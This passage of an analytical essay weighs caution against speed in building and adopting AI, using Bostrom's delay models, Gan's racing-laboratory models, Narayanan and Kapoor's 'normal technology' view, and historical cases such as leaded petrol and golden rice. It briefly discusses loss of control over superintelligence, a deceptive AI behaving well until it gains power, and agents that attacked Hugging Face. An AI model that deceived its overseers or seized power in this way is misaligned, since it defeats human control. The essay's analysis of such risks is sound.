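where p is the risk of an immediate launch, m₀ is the current death rate of 1/40 a year, and m₁ is the death rate of 1/1,400 after a successful launch. If research removes a share g of the remaining risk each year, r is −ln(1 − g). A negative result means that people should launch at once. The formula gives these delays:

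| Risk of an immediate launch | Research removes 1% of the risk a year | 5% a year | 10% a year | 50% a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | None | None | None | 7 months |
| 20% | None | None | 8 months | 2.6 years |
| 50% | None | 8.8 years | 9.4 years | 3.9 years |
| 80% | 14 years | 18 years | 14 years | 4.6 years |

Very slow research makes waiting nearly useless, and very fast research soon makes further waiting unnecessary, so the longest delays fall in between.

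The risk can still be high when the wait ends. If it starts at 50 percent and falls by 5 percent a year, the best time to launch under the formula is after almost nine years, when the chance that everyone dies is 32 percent.

These delays assume that a year of life centuries from now is worth as much as next year. If people discount the future at 3 percent a year, the best delay in that example rises from about 9 years to 15, because most of the extra life is far in the future. If life after the launch is also twice as good, the delay falls to about 6 years, because waiting then postpones a better life.

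Risk aversion lengthens the wait. Bostrom notes that few people would accept a coin flip between doubling their remaining lifespan and dying immediately. He accounts for this by valuing each extra year less the more years a person already has. People then launch immediately in fewer cases and wait longer in others, but they accept only somewhat less risk at launch.

### Fast development and a short pause

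Safety research may not progress at a constant rate. Bostrom expects moderate progress until developers have AI capable enough to transform the world, because until then researchers can only study weaker systems. Once such a system exists, they can test it in a restricted environment and use it to help with the research. He imagines weeks or months of very rapid progress, then about a year of fairly fast progress, and then a slowdown as researchers run out of easier problems.

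A pause is therefore most valuable just after developers have built the system and before they deploy it fully. In many of his scenarios the best pause lasts from a few months to a few years, and it can be worth speeding up development to reach that point sooner. He sums up this approach of fast development followed by cautious deployment as "swift to harbor, slow to berth", so his paper gives little support for putting a powerful new system into every hospital at once.

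Bostrom also has practical worries about pausing too early. People might decide that the pause was pointless and refuse to pause again when it mattered. Development might move to less careful countries or into secret military programmes. If chips and algorithms kept improving in the meantime, progress might be dangerously fast once the pause ended. A temporary ban might also become permanent. He finds it more attractive for the leading developer to use some of its lead to pause for safety work, because that pause ends by itself when a competitor catches up. But he thinks current leads last only a few months.

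These dangers are plausible, though Bostrom doesn't estimate how likely any of them is. He also concedes that calls for a pause might do good by attracting money for safety research. A problem with the late pause he favors is that a company with a finished and extremely valuable system would face great pressure to release it. As he says, safety tests are useful only if decision-makers act on the results.

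### Who bears the cost of waiting?

People with little time left lose the most from a delay. Suppose that superintelligence would add 20 years to anyone's life. For someone who otherwise has 5 years left, launching it now raises life expectancy if the risk that it kills everyone is below 1 − 5/25, or 80 percent. For someone with 60 years left, the threshold is 1 − 60/80, or 25 percent. If the risk is between those thresholds, launching now benefits the first person and harms the second, a conflict that an average over everyone doesn't show.

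Bostrom expects people who are poor or miserable to favour an earlier launch as well, because they have less to lose and more to gain. Life expectancy at birth is more than 25 years longer in the richest countries than in the poorest. Poorer populations are younger, but they still have fewer years left on average. He argues that policymakers who give extra weight to the worst off should accept a shorter delay.

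This assumes that the benefits reach everyone. If the new treatments were expensive and went to rich countries first, the poor would face the full risk of a launch and receive less of the benefit. Delaying today's tools could also harm some people more than others. Waymo reports 93 percent fewer injury crashes with pedestrians, so people who never use a driverless taxi may be among those who gain most from having them on the road.

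Bostrom disagrees with the view that people who have reached 70 have had a full life and gain little from more years. On that view, the young matter most, and they have reason to wait. He cites a study of hospital patients aged 80 or over, in which more than two thirds would give up at most one month of a remaining year in exchange for excellent health.

### Would it be right to kill 97 percent of people?

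One objection to Bostrom applies his simplest model to a superintelligence that would certainly kill 97 percent of humanity and give the other 3 percent lives of 1,400 years. Average life expectancy would rise from 40 to 42 years, so the model would favour building it, which nearly everyone would find monstrous. A 97 percent chance that everyone dies is in one way even worse, because in the first case the survivors could have children.

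Bostrom has replied that the model shows only when life expectancy rises, not what risk is acceptable. It leaves out fairness and the declining value of extra years, which is why he built the later models. He adds that killing people by lottery may be morally different from letting technology progress, even if the results are equally good. He also objects that a lottery treats people very unequally in the end.

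His first answer is fair, but the problem remains in the later models, since the recommended launch in one of them has a 32 percent chance of killing everyone. The distinction between killing and letting technology progress is also less convincing when developers know the risk and choose to launch anyway.

### What about future generations?

Human extinction would also prevent the lives of everyone who might otherwise be born. Bostrom made this point in his earlier work, but in the new paper he leaves an analysis of it for later.

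Bostrom's decision about whose interests to count matters much more than the exact optimal launch date, because even a little concern for future people changes his results a great deal. In his example with a 50 percent starting risk, launching after almost 9 years gives people now alive an average of about 774 more years. If they would give up a tenth of that to protect later generations, they could wait nearly 22 years, and the risk at launch would fall from 32 to 16 percent.

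The mathematician Olle Häggström was shocked that Bostrom, who is known for warning about extinction, had published such a paper. In *Full speed ahead!*, he argues that Bostrom can't avoid responsibility for the paper's conclusion by saying he was only exploring one moral view, because Bostrom chose to publish this analysis first. Häggström also thinks the paper misjudges what people want. He says most people wouldn't accept even a 1 percent risk of dying in an AI catastrophe in 2030 for the chance to live to 1,000.

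Bostrom has replied to such critics that he doesn't endorse the person-affecting view as the whole truth about ethics, but thinks it could be one part of a more complex view. He considers working out its implications to be normal philosophy. He also points out that governments spend far more on their present citizens than on people who might live centuries from now. That is true, but a government that spends little on the distant future can still care whether there is one. Many people alive today also care a great deal about whether their grandchildren will have a world to live in, so even their own preferences cover more than how long and how well they will live.

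Häggström also complains that Bostrom doesn't discuss consent. He would want a solid majority of the world's population to agree before anyone launched superintelligence. The surgery analogy supports Häggström, since surgeons need their patients' permission. But supporters of a long delay haven't asked dying people whether they agree to wait either.

### Are there other ways to save the dying?

In *But what about the benefits of smarter-than-human AI?*, Yudkowsky accepts that superintelligence could do enormous good and would consider it a tragedy if humanity never built any. He objects to the idea that people must have those benefits now or never. He argues that if a rushed superintelligence kills everyone, the sick die too. He would rather help them through ordinary medical research, AI built for narrow medical tasks, and preserving people's brains after death in the hope that later doctors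 can revive them.

If a rushed launch is almost certain to be fatal, he is clearly right. If the risk is 10 percent, his argument is much weaker, because a patient with two years left may have no better chance of surviving. Nobody has revived a preserved brain, and ordinary research may not produce a cure in time.

Bostrom agrees that better medicine would justify a longer wait. If people became confident that age-related decline would slow by 90 percent within five years, he suggests, they might reasonably postpone superintelligence for 50 years. But he has said that progress against ageing has been slow, and that hardly anyone signs up for brain preservation, even though there is a decent chance that current methods already work. Supporters of a pause on superintelligence therefore have a strong reason to push for faster adoption of narrow medical AI, which would make the pause less harmful.

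### How much is extra wealth worth?

Superintelligence might also make people much richer. In *The A.I. Dilemma* (2024), the economist Charles Jones imagined a society deciding how long to run AI that speeds up growth but brings a constant yearly risk of extinction. His answer depends heavily on how fast extra consumption loses value as people grow richer, as Bostrom explains in a footnote.

How much risk of death someone should accept for AI's benefits depends on how much they value extra income. Suppose that life at today's income is worth 5 units to them, death is worth 0, and AI would double their income ten times, raising it about a thousandfold. If each doubling adds 0.5 units, their life would be worth 10, and they should accept a risk of death of up to 50 percent. If the first doubling adds 0.5 units and each later one adds half as much as the one before, their life would be worth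 just under 6, and they should accept a risk of at most about 17 percent. No amount of further wealth would raise that limit noticeably.

Jones also finds that people should tolerate far more risk if AI reduces deaths from other causes. In the second case, also doubling people's lifespan would raise the value of their life to about 12 and the tolerable risk to 58 percent. For people with comfortable incomes, how much AI risk to accept should therefore depend more on the expected gains in health than on the expected gains in wages.

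### The price of one form of restraint

*Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026) estimates what AI users would give up under a particular safety policy. The scenario runs from when AI can fully automate software engineering to when it beats the best human experts at virtually all intellectual tasks. At full speed, this takes 18 months, with a 75 percent chance that humans permanently lose control.

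A regulator wants to cap the monthly risk at about 1.6 percent for each of three companies, without delaying any stage of development by more than a year, because a longer delay might let a rival catch up. Under Gan's policy, a company first spends 12 months using all its computing power for safety research. It then follows its original development schedule, a year late. Its computing power quadruples during that year, so it can develop at the original pace with an eighth of its computing power instead of half, and use the rest for safety.

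The chance of catastrophe falls to 8 percent. Customers get no service for the first 30 months, but they lose only 13 percent of the value of five years of AI services. The percentage is low because Gan expects the services to be far more valuable later.

A clinic that had kept its old way of taking notes could manage for 30 months without AI, but one whose staff had forgotten how to work without it might have to close. Gan's calculation doesn't include that kind of disruption. Cautious adoption could therefore make caution in building AI less disruptive, even if it didn't directly slow development.

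Gan's figures of 18 months and 75 percent are judgments by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group that has proposed ways to pace AI development. Gan infers how productive safety research is from the group's guess that strict outside risk assessment would cut the chance of catastrophe to about 40 percent. The 8 percent figure assumes that safety research is about 30 percent less productive than Gan infers. At the inferred productivity, it would be 2 percent. Surveys of AI researchers have given much lower median estimates of the risk, from 5 to 10 percent. If those are right, the policy could lower the risk by at most 5 to 10 percentage points.

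The loss from delay also depends on how productive safety research is. If the regulator could be sure that it was at least as productive as Gan infers, a policy with seven and a half months of safety research at the start would meet both requirements while sacrificing 4.1 percent of five years' services. If safety research achieved nothing, limiting the computing power available for development could even do harm, because people would spend longer living with dangerous models. In one of Gan's examples, the limit raises the chance of catastrophe by 5.4 percentage points.

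Gan's model also tests Bostrom's reasoning for a late pause. If safety research is equally productive throughout, a 12-month pause works best at the start and cuts the chance of catastrophe from 75 to 15 percent. A later pause is clearly better only if stronger models make safety research much more productive and much of what researchers learned earlier goes out of date. When Gan assumes that productivity triples and half the early knowledge is lost, the best pause starts in the tenth month and leaves a 27 percent risk, compared with 30 percent for an immediate pause. The gain from waiting is small, and a laboratory that waits may exceed the monthly risk limit before its pause begins.

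## What is the case for putting innovation first?

Innovation-first advocates think delay does serious harm. They can still accept some of it, but they object to making it the default. Other people support similar policies for different reasons. Some would rather prepare for many kinds of damage than try to prevent one feared invention, and others expect rivals to keep developing AI regardless.

### Permission by default

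The philosopher Max More proposed an alternative to the precautionary principle in *The Proactionary Principle* (2005). He puts the burden of proof on people who want to restrict a technology. They should consider a restriction only if the possible harm is fairly likely and severe, and they should keep the restriction proportionate and plan to review it later. They must also estimate what everyone would lose without the technology. Adam Thierer, a technology-policy analyst, made a similar case in his book *Permissionless Innovation* (2014). He argues that people should be free by default to try new technologies and business models, and that governments can deal with any problems later.

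Both believe that using a technology is the best way to find and fix its harms. Designers can't foresee everything that users will do, and users often adapt to faults. If a product injures someone, More prefers the traditional legal remedy, which makes the company liable in proportion to the risk it could have foreseen. He compares a precautionary ban to an injunction issued without a court.

They also argue that regulators notice the harms of allowing a technology more than the harms of blocking it. Econlib (2007) makes the same point about More's principle, saying that prevented progress is as much a loss as the losses people see. Suppose a regulator has to decide on 100 new medical AI tools. Ninety would each save 10 lives a year, and ten would each kill 20 people a year. If she bans them all, 900 people die each year whom the good tools would have saved, but nobody knows who they were.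 If she allows them all, the bad tools kill 200 people a year. Only the families of those 200 know to complain to her, so she has a strong incentive to ban too much.

In the same example, permission by default saves more lives than testing first if the regulator withdraws the bad tools within four and a half years. If she tests every tool for a year and then rejects the ten bad ones, the good ones save 8,100 lives over ten years. If she allows every tool at once and withdraws the bad ones after t years, the tools save a net 9,000 − 200t lives over the same period.

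Suppose one of the bad tools kills 10,000 people in its first month. Withdrawing the tool afterwards doesn't help them, so testing it first would have been better if the tests had revealed the fault. Trial and error requires survivors and errors that people can reverse, so it can't work if the error causes human extinction.

More and Thierer both leave some room for this objection. More prioritizes irreversible harms over temporary ones, but also immediate threats over distant ones. Thierer would allow precaution against harms that are tangible, immediate, irreversible and catastrophic. This emphasis on immediacy is a problem because once a threat from superintelligence is immediate, it may be too late to do anything about it.

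More's rule about the burden of proof has the same weakness as the precautionary rule it reverses. Nobody can prove whether a machine that hasn't been built would cause a catastrophe, so whichever side has to prove its case will lose. This matters much less for ordinary harms, because both sides can run trials.

Developers are also biased, in the opposite direction from regulators. Holbrook and Briggle (2013) point out in *Knowing and acting* that companies producing fossil fuels gain from acting early and don't bear the full burden of the contamination. Liability can't correct this bias when the harm is a catastrophe, because the company couldn't pay the damages. An interview in Breakthrough Institute's *The Rise of the Up-Wingers Part Two* suggests a compromise in which permission is the general rule and supporters of precaution have to justify each exception. Someone could accept this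 compromise and still support caution about superintelligence.

### The techno-optimist manifesto

The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen, whose firm invests in AI companies, published *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto* in October 2023. He calls the precautionary principle an enemy and treats talk of existential risk as part of a campaign to demoralise society.

In the manifesto, Andreessen argues that economies grow through larger populations, more natural resources or better technology, and that only technology can sustain growth indefinitely. He cites an estimate by the economist William Nordhaus that inventors capture about 2 percent of the value of their inventions. If that is right, blocking a typical invention costs everyone else about 49 times what it costs the inventor. He also argues that AI could prevent deaths from disease and car crashes, so slowing it down would lead to more deaths.

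The argument about growth is a good reason to want new technology, but it doesn't justify allowing every new technology, because the Nordhaus estimate covers only benefits. If inventors also bear only a small share of the harm they cause, they will take too many risks. The argument about lives is convincing for tools that already work, such as Waymo's taxis. It is incomplete for superintelligence, because Andreessen doesn't subtract the people AI might kill. Bostrom also counts the deaths that delay causes, but he includes the possibility that AI kills people in his calculations.

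Much of the rest of the manifesto is assertion without argument. Andreessen calls deaths that faster AI development could have prevented a form of murder, but he doesn't apply the term to deaths that AI might cause. The manifesto also contains no real argument that people could control a superintelligence. He had offered one a few months earlier in *Why AI Will Save the World*, where he wrote that AI has no wish to kill anyone because it is math and code, not a living thing that evolved to survive.

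Other supporters of technology have answered this. Breakthrough Journal's *p(Doom) Is Stupid* doubts forecasts of doom and sees little evidence that the agents that attacked Hugging Face acted of their own volition. But it adds that software "need not be autonomous, much less self aware, to do terrible damage". An AI may therefore need safeguards even if it has no desires of its own.

### Preparing for damage instead of preventing superintelligence

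Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists known for criticizing AI hype, are much more willing to regulate. *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), their essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, calls superintelligence an incoherent idea. By "normal" they mean comparable to electricity or the internet, which transformed society over decades while people stayed in charge.

Narayanan and Kapoor distinguish capability, which is what a system can do, from power, which is its ability to change the world around it. A chess program has superhuman capability but no power beyond the board. They expect AI's capability to increase indefinitely, but they think people can decide how much power to give it. Many researchers who fear superintelligence expect a sufficiently capable system to gain power whatever people do, so they concentrate on giving it good aims.

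A bank that followed Narayanan and Kapoor's approach might give an AI agent access only to the accounts it needs, monitor what it does, make its payments reversible, and stop it automatically if losses pass a limit. The bank could do all of this without knowing the agent's aims.

They also expect people to hand over power slowly where mistakes are dangerous. They examined about 50 uses of software that predicts people's behaviour, such as whether someone will commit a crime or mistreat a child. Most relied on decades-old statistical techniques. One reason is that complex models are hard to test for every situation they will meet. Another is that learning from experience takes longer when errors are harmful. The program AlphaZero learned chess in hours by playing against itself, while self-driving cars took more than two decades, because engineers could expand their road tests only as far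 as safety allowed.

Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that an AI has to behave well in minor jobs before anyone trusts it with important ones. For example, nobody would let a robot run a factory if it had stolen paperclips because its owner wanted them quickly. They are in effect predicting that organisations will adopt AI cautiously in any case.

A deceptive AI could behave well in minor jobs until it had enough power to stop pretending. Narayanan and Kapoor regard this as an engineering problem, since people can study a model's inner workings and add more layers of defence. That is reasonable for present systems, but it depends on people still being able to detect deception as AI becomes more capable.

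### Does the evidence from 2026 support them?

AI adoption is still mostly limited. Many firms use AI, but their executives use it very little, and few small businesses have built it fully into their core operations. Mint's *Data-centre slowdown* contrasts AI's success in advanced mathematics with the writer's bank, which still has no chatbot that can reliably sort out a funds transfer. Large companies are moving faster with agents, although a company can scale up an agent without trusting it with dangerous work.

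One obstacle is reliability. In a paper described by Berkman Klein Center (2026), Kapoor, Narayanan and others call for developers to measure reliability separately from accuracy, because reliability has lagged behind. For example, two agents might each order the right blood test 95 percent of the time. If one always fails on the same rare test, a doctor can order that test herself, but she has to check every order from an agent that fails unpredictably.

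The Hugging Face attack is harder to fit with Narayanan and Kapoor's claim that AI's risks come mainly from deployment rather than development. The agents' developer was still testing them, and Hugging Face had never given them any power. Slow adoption by banks and hospitals doesn't protect against that. In May 2026, two months before the attack, AI as Normal Technology's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* had acknowledged the related problem that an attacker can use AI to cause harm without waiting for organisations to adopt it.

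AI companies also adopt AI quickly. Noahpinion's *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?* reports that METR guessed AI was responsible for perhaps 80 percent of a recent acceleration in Anthropic's progress. That guess depends on unpublished data and Anthropic's own measure of capability. The article also cites the writer Ramez Naam, who sees no acceleration in AI progress generally and notes that AI can automate only short pieces of research.

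Narayanan (2026) qualifies the theory in *What will be left for us to work on?*, saying that it holds "unless and until" something breaks the pattern, such as AI that improves itself. In a note that September, he argued that even if AI did every task people could specify, people would still have to do the hard-to-specify work between tasks. He considers this bottleneck essential for keeping control. A process in which AI improves AI without people could remove it, and he thinks such a process is a better target for regulation than superintelligence or the amount of computing power a company uses. Regulating that process would be a fairly demanding form of caution in building AI.

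His disagreement with people who expect superintelligence soon is therefore partly about timing. In *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct*, Dan Williams (2026) notes that each of their main claims is about both the direction of change and its speed and scale. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that AI will become far more capable but expect its effects to take decades.

### Policies that work in more than one future

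Narayanan and Kapoor don't think experts will settle this dispute in time to guide policy, and they distrust estimates of the probability of catastrophe. They therefore recommend resilience, meaning steps that people take in advance to limit the damage if something goes wrong. They compare how policies would perform if AI is a normal technology and if it isn't:

| Policy | If AI is a normal technology | If someone can build superintelligence |
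|---|---|---|
| Incident reporting, early-warning systems, protection for whistleblowers | Helps | Helps |
| Open release of powerful models | Helps by increasing competition and equipping defenders | Could make a dangerous system harder to control |
| Rules that keep powerful AI in a few hands | Concentrate power and let one flaw affect everyone | Might help to contain it |

They fully support the first row and cautiously support the second, and would change course if AI developed differently than they expect. They reject the third row, partly because knowledge of how to build AI is already widespread and training costs keep falling. They add that a liberal state shouldn't restrict people's freedom because of beliefs that reasonable people can reject.

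The first row is the strongest part of their case because even people who fear superintelligence can support it. The second is harder to defend by their own standards. Once a company has published a model, people keep copies, so a government that later changes its policy can't recall it. Choosing openness over restriction also requires judging which future is more likely, even if nobody states a probability. And resilience helps only if people are able to recover from the disaster. If a superintelligence could take power without permission, backup systems and incident reports would achieve little.

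### Competition between firms

Another objection to caution is that rivals will use whatever advantage a cautious competitor gives up. This depends on who is competing.

The case for putting innovation first is strongest for firms where AI greatly cuts costs or improves service. Mint predicts that once some banks have vastly better chatbots, others will have to adopt them too. But most large organisations don't yet report any effect of AI on their profits, so a firm that spends three months on a trial is unlikely to lose its market.

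Companies that rush can also lose to more careful competitors. Narayanan and Kapoor compare four companies that worked on self-driving cars. Waymo expanded conservatively and became the leader. Cruise moved more aggressively, lost its licence and fell behind, and Uber had to sell its self-driving unit. Tesla, which critics accuse of using customers as testers, faces lawsuits. Four companies are too few to prove much, but it is plausible that carelessness hurts a company when people can trace a crash back to it.

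Social media companies had less reason to be careful, because it is hard to show that a particular feed harmed a particular person. In such markets, regulation can make companies take more responsibility for the harm they cause, as it did with food and mining safety. Competition is then a reason to adopt common rules rather than abandon caution.

### Competition between laboratories

*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) models three AI laboratories going through the same stage of development as in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, with the same assumed speed and risk. Each laboratory chooses what share of its computing power to use to make AI more capable. A catastrophe at any laboratory ruins all three, but a laboratory that finishes early has a better chance of winning a commercial prize.

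Gan measures danger as cumulative hazard, H, which gives a probability of catastrophe of 1 − e^(−H). One more month of delay lowers H because safety researchers have longer to work. A racing laboratory will accept the extra month only if H falls by at least

N × r + κ × (N − 1) × π

where N is the number of laboratories, r is the monthly discount rate, κ is how strongly a head start improves the odds of winning, and π is the prize's share of everything the industry stands to gain. With Gan's values, this comes to

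3 × 0.0025 + 0.075 × 2 × 0.5 = 0.0825

If one rule sets the pace for all three laboratories, the threshold is only r, or 0.0025, because nobody gains a head start and the industry counts all of the danger instead of a third of it. Racing laboratories will wait another month only if doing so reduces the danger by 33 times as much.

| | Length of this stage | Probability of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
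| All three race | 18 months | 75% |
| One slows down to the common pace, the others choose their own | About 20 months for the others | 57% |
| Common rule with at most 12 months' delay | 30 months | 47% |
| Common rule with no limit on delay | 69 months | 6% |

The race argument is partly right, because restraint by one laboratory achieves only about a quarter of what it would if all three had to adopt it. But one laboratory's restraint still lowers the risk by 18 percentage points, and in this case its rivals slow down a little too. Anyone who uses the race as a reason to do nothing also has to explain why a common rule wouldn't be better.

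The numbers depend heavily on Gan's assumptions. He chose κ to make the model produce the racing speed he assumed, so the model doesn't prove that real laboratories race for the prize. No value of κ produces that speed if the risk at full speed is below about 12 percent, as it is in the median estimates from surveys of AI researchers. If the risk at full speed is 25 percent, a common rule lowers the risk to about 4 percent, a smaller but still large gain.

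Winning the AI race may also be worth less than the laboratories think. Mint notes that the lead in AI changes hands regularly and doubts that any winner could stay ahead forever. In Gan's model, the racing risk would fall from 75 to 49 percent if a head start mattered half as much.

Gan also finds that complete openness could end the race. If every laboratory published its findings immediately, nobody could get ahead, and all would slow to the common pace. This is a safety argument for the openness that Narayanan and Kapoor support. However, real companies publish late and keep some findings private, and foreign rivals would also benefit from openness.

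### Competition between states

In autumn 2026 the American government relied mainly on voluntary commitments. On 29 September President Trump and the heads of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The companies promised internal controls, a team to check them, an outside auditor and a board committee to oversee the results. The accord has no penalties and doesn't limit how fast anyone develops AI. In Gan's model, raising the share of computing power each laboratory devotes to safety from 5 to 25 percent lowers the risk only from 75 to 54 percent, because the laboratories respond by racing faster.

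In *Slippery slop*, Lina Khan, a former chair of the Federal Trade Commission, says Trump promised "tremendous self-regulation". She would rather enforce existing laws on negligence and defective products, and have Congress consider mandatory testing and independent supervision. She also suggests breaking up the AI giants. In Gan's main model, adding laboratories makes each of them race harder, so a break-up that created more developers could increase the danger. A break-up might avoid this if it only separated developers from their suppliers and sales channels.

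A US law can bind American companies but not Chinese ones. Axios reported in *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026) that the two governments had agreed to hold talks on AI that September. The US government also announced a channel for discussing AI incidents. Talks could help both sides recognise a shared danger, but they don't stop either from racing.

A simple game with invented numbers shows why each side's beliefs about the danger matter. Suppose that a state gains 10 if it builds superintelligence first and controls it, while its rival loses 5. If nobody controls it, both lose 100. When both race, each is equally likely to win, but the chance of losing control is twice as high as when only one does. The table gives one state's expected result:

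| | Rival races, danger 10% | Rival holds back, danger 5% | Rival races, danger 20% | Rival holds back, danger 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| This state races | −7.75 | 4.5 | −18 | −1 |
| This state holds back | −9.75 | 0 | −14.5 | 0 |

The danger in each column is the chance of losing control if this state races. If it holds back, the chance is half as high when the rival races and zero when the rival also holds back. In the first two columns, the state does better by racing, whatever its rival does, even though both would be better off if neither raced. In the last two columns, where the danger is twice as high, the state does better by holding back, whatever its rival does.

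So the objection that nobody wins a race to an uncontrollable system is decisive only if leaders think the danger is high enough. Some people in the race say it is. According to Common Dreams' *Urgent Calls to Halt AI Race Grow*, Meta's head of AI, Alexandr Wang, warned that people could lose control of self-improving AI and urged the whole industry to leave its "default path". The objection doesn't apply to races for weaker systems that a government could control, such as AI for cyberattacks.

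States also compete in how widely they use AI. The political scientist Jeffrey Ding has shown that a country's ability to spread new technology through its economy greatly affects its power. This is probably the best version of the race argument for faster adoption. But spreading a technology takes years, and careless use first harms the country responsible. Leaving military AI aside, Narayanan and Kapoor compare AI in ordinary use to nuclear power, which led to a public backlash in many countries, rather than to nuclear weapons, which led to an arms race.

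### Which positions oppose cautious adoption?

| Position | Caution in using AI | Limits on building AI |
|---|---|---|
| Proactionary principle and permissionless innovation | Oppose it as a general legal requirement | Oppose them without strong evidence of serious harm |
| Techno-optimist manifesto | Opposes it | Opposes them |
| AI as a normal technology | Supports it where mistakes are dangerous | Opposes keeping AI in a few hands, but could accept rules on AI that improves itself |
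| Competition between firms | Opposes it where rivals would gain a real advantage | Has little bearing |
| Competition between laboratories | Has little bearing | Opposes limits on only one laboratory |
| Competition between states | Opposes it where wider use would increase national power | Opposes limits on only one country |

More and Thierer object mainly to governments that forbid things in advance. They don't object to a clinic choosing to try an AI agent with two doctors first, since the freedom to innovate includes the freedom to go slowly. Their view conflicts with cautious adoption when a law requires every clinic to start that way.

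Opponents of a ban on superintelligence can still accept checks on AI. The Persuasion essay that attacks the idea of superintelligence calls for independent experts to monitor, test and approve at least the more powerful systems. Supporters of limits on development can also want people to use more AI. In Gan's model, a common rule moves computing power from research to serving customers, so people would wait longer for better AI but could use more of the existing AI.

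## How has precaution fared with earlier technologies?

Innovation-first advocates say that excessive caution has killed people, and supporters of precaution say that ignoring warnings has. Both can point to real cases, but working out how often each mistake happens is much harder, and applying the answer to superintelligence is harder still.

### Warnings that people ignored

The European Environment Agency's *Late lessons from early warnings* (2001) covers 14 hazards that people were slow to control. It dates the first clear warning about asbestos to 1898, but Britain didn't ban the last type until 1999.

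The agency says such delays happen partly because prevention has immediate costs for identifiable firms, while the harm from doing nothing is spread out and comes later. Innovation-first advocates claim the opposite, that regulators notice the victims of a new product more than the victims of delay. Each is right about a different kind of harm, since the victims are obvious when a medical tool kills 20 patients but not when a pollutant slightly damages millions of children.

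Leaded petrol was that kind of pollutant. Needleman and Gee, in *Lead in petrol 'makes the mind give way'*, explain that General Motors wanted to stop its new Cadillac engine from knocking, which happens when petrol ignites too early. The company's chief chemist, Thomas Midgley, found that a lead compound stopped the knocking. In 1922 the chemist Mansfield Clark warned the US Public Health Service that lead dust would probably linger over busy streets. When the Surgeon General asked the company about the danger, Midgley replied that the average street would probably have too little lead to detect, although "no actual experimental data has been taken".

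In the autumn of 1924 lead poisoning killed five workers at one plant in New Jersey, and New York State banned leaded petrol. The US Bureau of Mines then published animal experiments that seemed to show the public was safe. General Motors had paid for the experiments, and the company that made the additive had the right to approve the drafts. Critics objected that the experiments were too short and used too few animals. At a conference in 1925 the Yale physiologist Yandell Henderson predicted that the poisoning would develop so gradually that nearly everyone would be using leaded petrol before the public noticed.

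Clark was right about leaded gasoline, but the United States only began phasing it out in the 1970s, about 50 years after his warning. Algeria, the last country to sell it for cars, stopped in 2021. McFarland, Hauer and Reuben estimated in 2022 that lead exposure had lowered the IQs of Americans alive in 2015 by a total of about 824 million points, an average of 2.6 each. The estimate depends on how strongly lead in the blood affects intelligence, and it leaves out heart and kidney disease. Restricting leaded gasoline early would probably have done much less harm, because experts already considered an alcohol additive equally effective and cleaner.

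But people had known for nearly two thousand years that lead damages the mind. Clark and Henderson could explain what the harm would be and how it would reach people, so they didn't need a special rule for unpredictable dangers. Nobody has comparable knowledge of superintelligence. The closer parallel with AI is that, for decades, the companies selling the product supplied most of the evidence about its safety and treated a lack of evidence of harm as evidence that the product was safe.

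### Precaution that did harm

After the accident at the Fukushima Daiichi nuclear plant in 2011, Japan shut down all its reactors and burned more fossil fuel. Electricity prices rose more in regions where power companies had relied more on nuclear energy. Neidell, Uchida and Veronesi, in *Be Cautious with the Precautionary Principle* (2019), used these regional differences to estimate how much electricity use fell as prices rose, and how many more people died in very cold weather as a result. They estimated at least 1,280 additional deaths from 2011 to 2014 in 21 cities with 28 percent of Japan's population, and compared this with 1,232 deaths from the accident itself. The final version was published in 2021 as *The unintended effects from halting nuclear power production*.

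The main problem with the comparison is that closing the other reactors couldn't save anyone who had died because of the first accident. The closure should be judged by how many deaths it could have prevented. If running the reactors for those four years carried a 1 percent chance of an accident that killed 50,000 people, the closure prevented 500 expected deaths and was a mistake. If the chance was 5 percent, it prevented 2,500 and was worthwhile, at least on this count. Some of the harm also came from the higher prices, and the government could have reduced it by paying for people's heating. The estimate is still strong evidence that a precaution can kill people who have nothing to do with the original danger. Most of the deaths attributed to the accident also came from a precaution, the evacuation, which was very hard on elderly people.

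People blocked golden rice before it came into use. Scientists had modified the rice to produce beta-carotene, which the body turns into vitamin A. A lack of vitamin A blinds 250,000 to 500,000 children a year, and more than half of them die within a year of losing their sight. In *The economic power of the Golden Rice opposition*, Wesseler and Zilberman (2014) used earlier research and fairly pessimistic assumptions to estimate that India would have saved about 204,000 years of healthy life a year if farmers had started growing the rice in 2002. Over a decade, that is about 2 million years, or 1.4 million after discounting at 3 percent a year.

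Their other main figure, $199 million a year, is easy to mistake for the cost of the delay. They were trying to work out how large a cost the Indian government must have feared for waiting to make sense. Let N be the net value of the rice, q the chance that the fears are unfounded, h the yearly rate at which the government might find out, and μ the discount rate. In their model, waiting is better if the feared cost is above

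N × (μ + (1 − q)h) / (μ + h)

With N at $2.76 billion, q at 0.5, h at 0.1 and μ at about 0.03, this comes to $1.7 billion, or $199 million a year for ten years. The delay cost about $707 million, if a year of healthy life is valued at only $500. The threshold may be too low, because the model subtracts the whole feared cost from the value of immediate approval, even though the fears have a 50% chance of being wrong. If the model subtracted the cost only when the fears were correct, the threshold would double.

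The most serious criticism concerns the starting date. According to AgWeb's *Golden Rice Separates Reason, Radicalism*, a member of the project's board expected the first request for approval in 2016 or early 2017, followed by a couple of years of testing. Regulators couldn't delay approval of the rice before anyone had applied for it. Wesseler and Zilberman think regulation also slowed development, which is plausible because the developers had to prepare safety evidence that ordinary crops don't need. But if the rice wouldn't have been ready before 2012 under any rules, regulation caused none of the 1.4 million lost years. In a 2016 reply to critics, *Golden Rice: no progress to be seen. Do we still need it?*, Wesseler and Zilberman maintained that misguided regulation had caused the loss of millions of years of healthy life.

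### How often is precaution mistaken?

In every case in the European Environment Agency's 2001 collection, people had ignored warnings, so the collection couldn't show how often warnings turn out to be wrong. The editors had asked industry representatives for examples of unnecessary precaution but received none they considered suitable. The second volume of *Late lessons from early warnings* (2013) therefore includes a review of alleged false alarms.

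For this review, Hansen and Tickner, in *The precautionary principle and false alarms*, searched the literature and interviewed experts from industry, universities and campaign groups. They found 88 cases that somebody had called an overreaction. They accepted a case as a false alarm only if regulators had acted and later evidence showed, with at least 67 percent confidence, that the suspected risk didn't exist. Their list of cases gives these totals:

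| Hansen and Tickner's verdict | Cases | Example |
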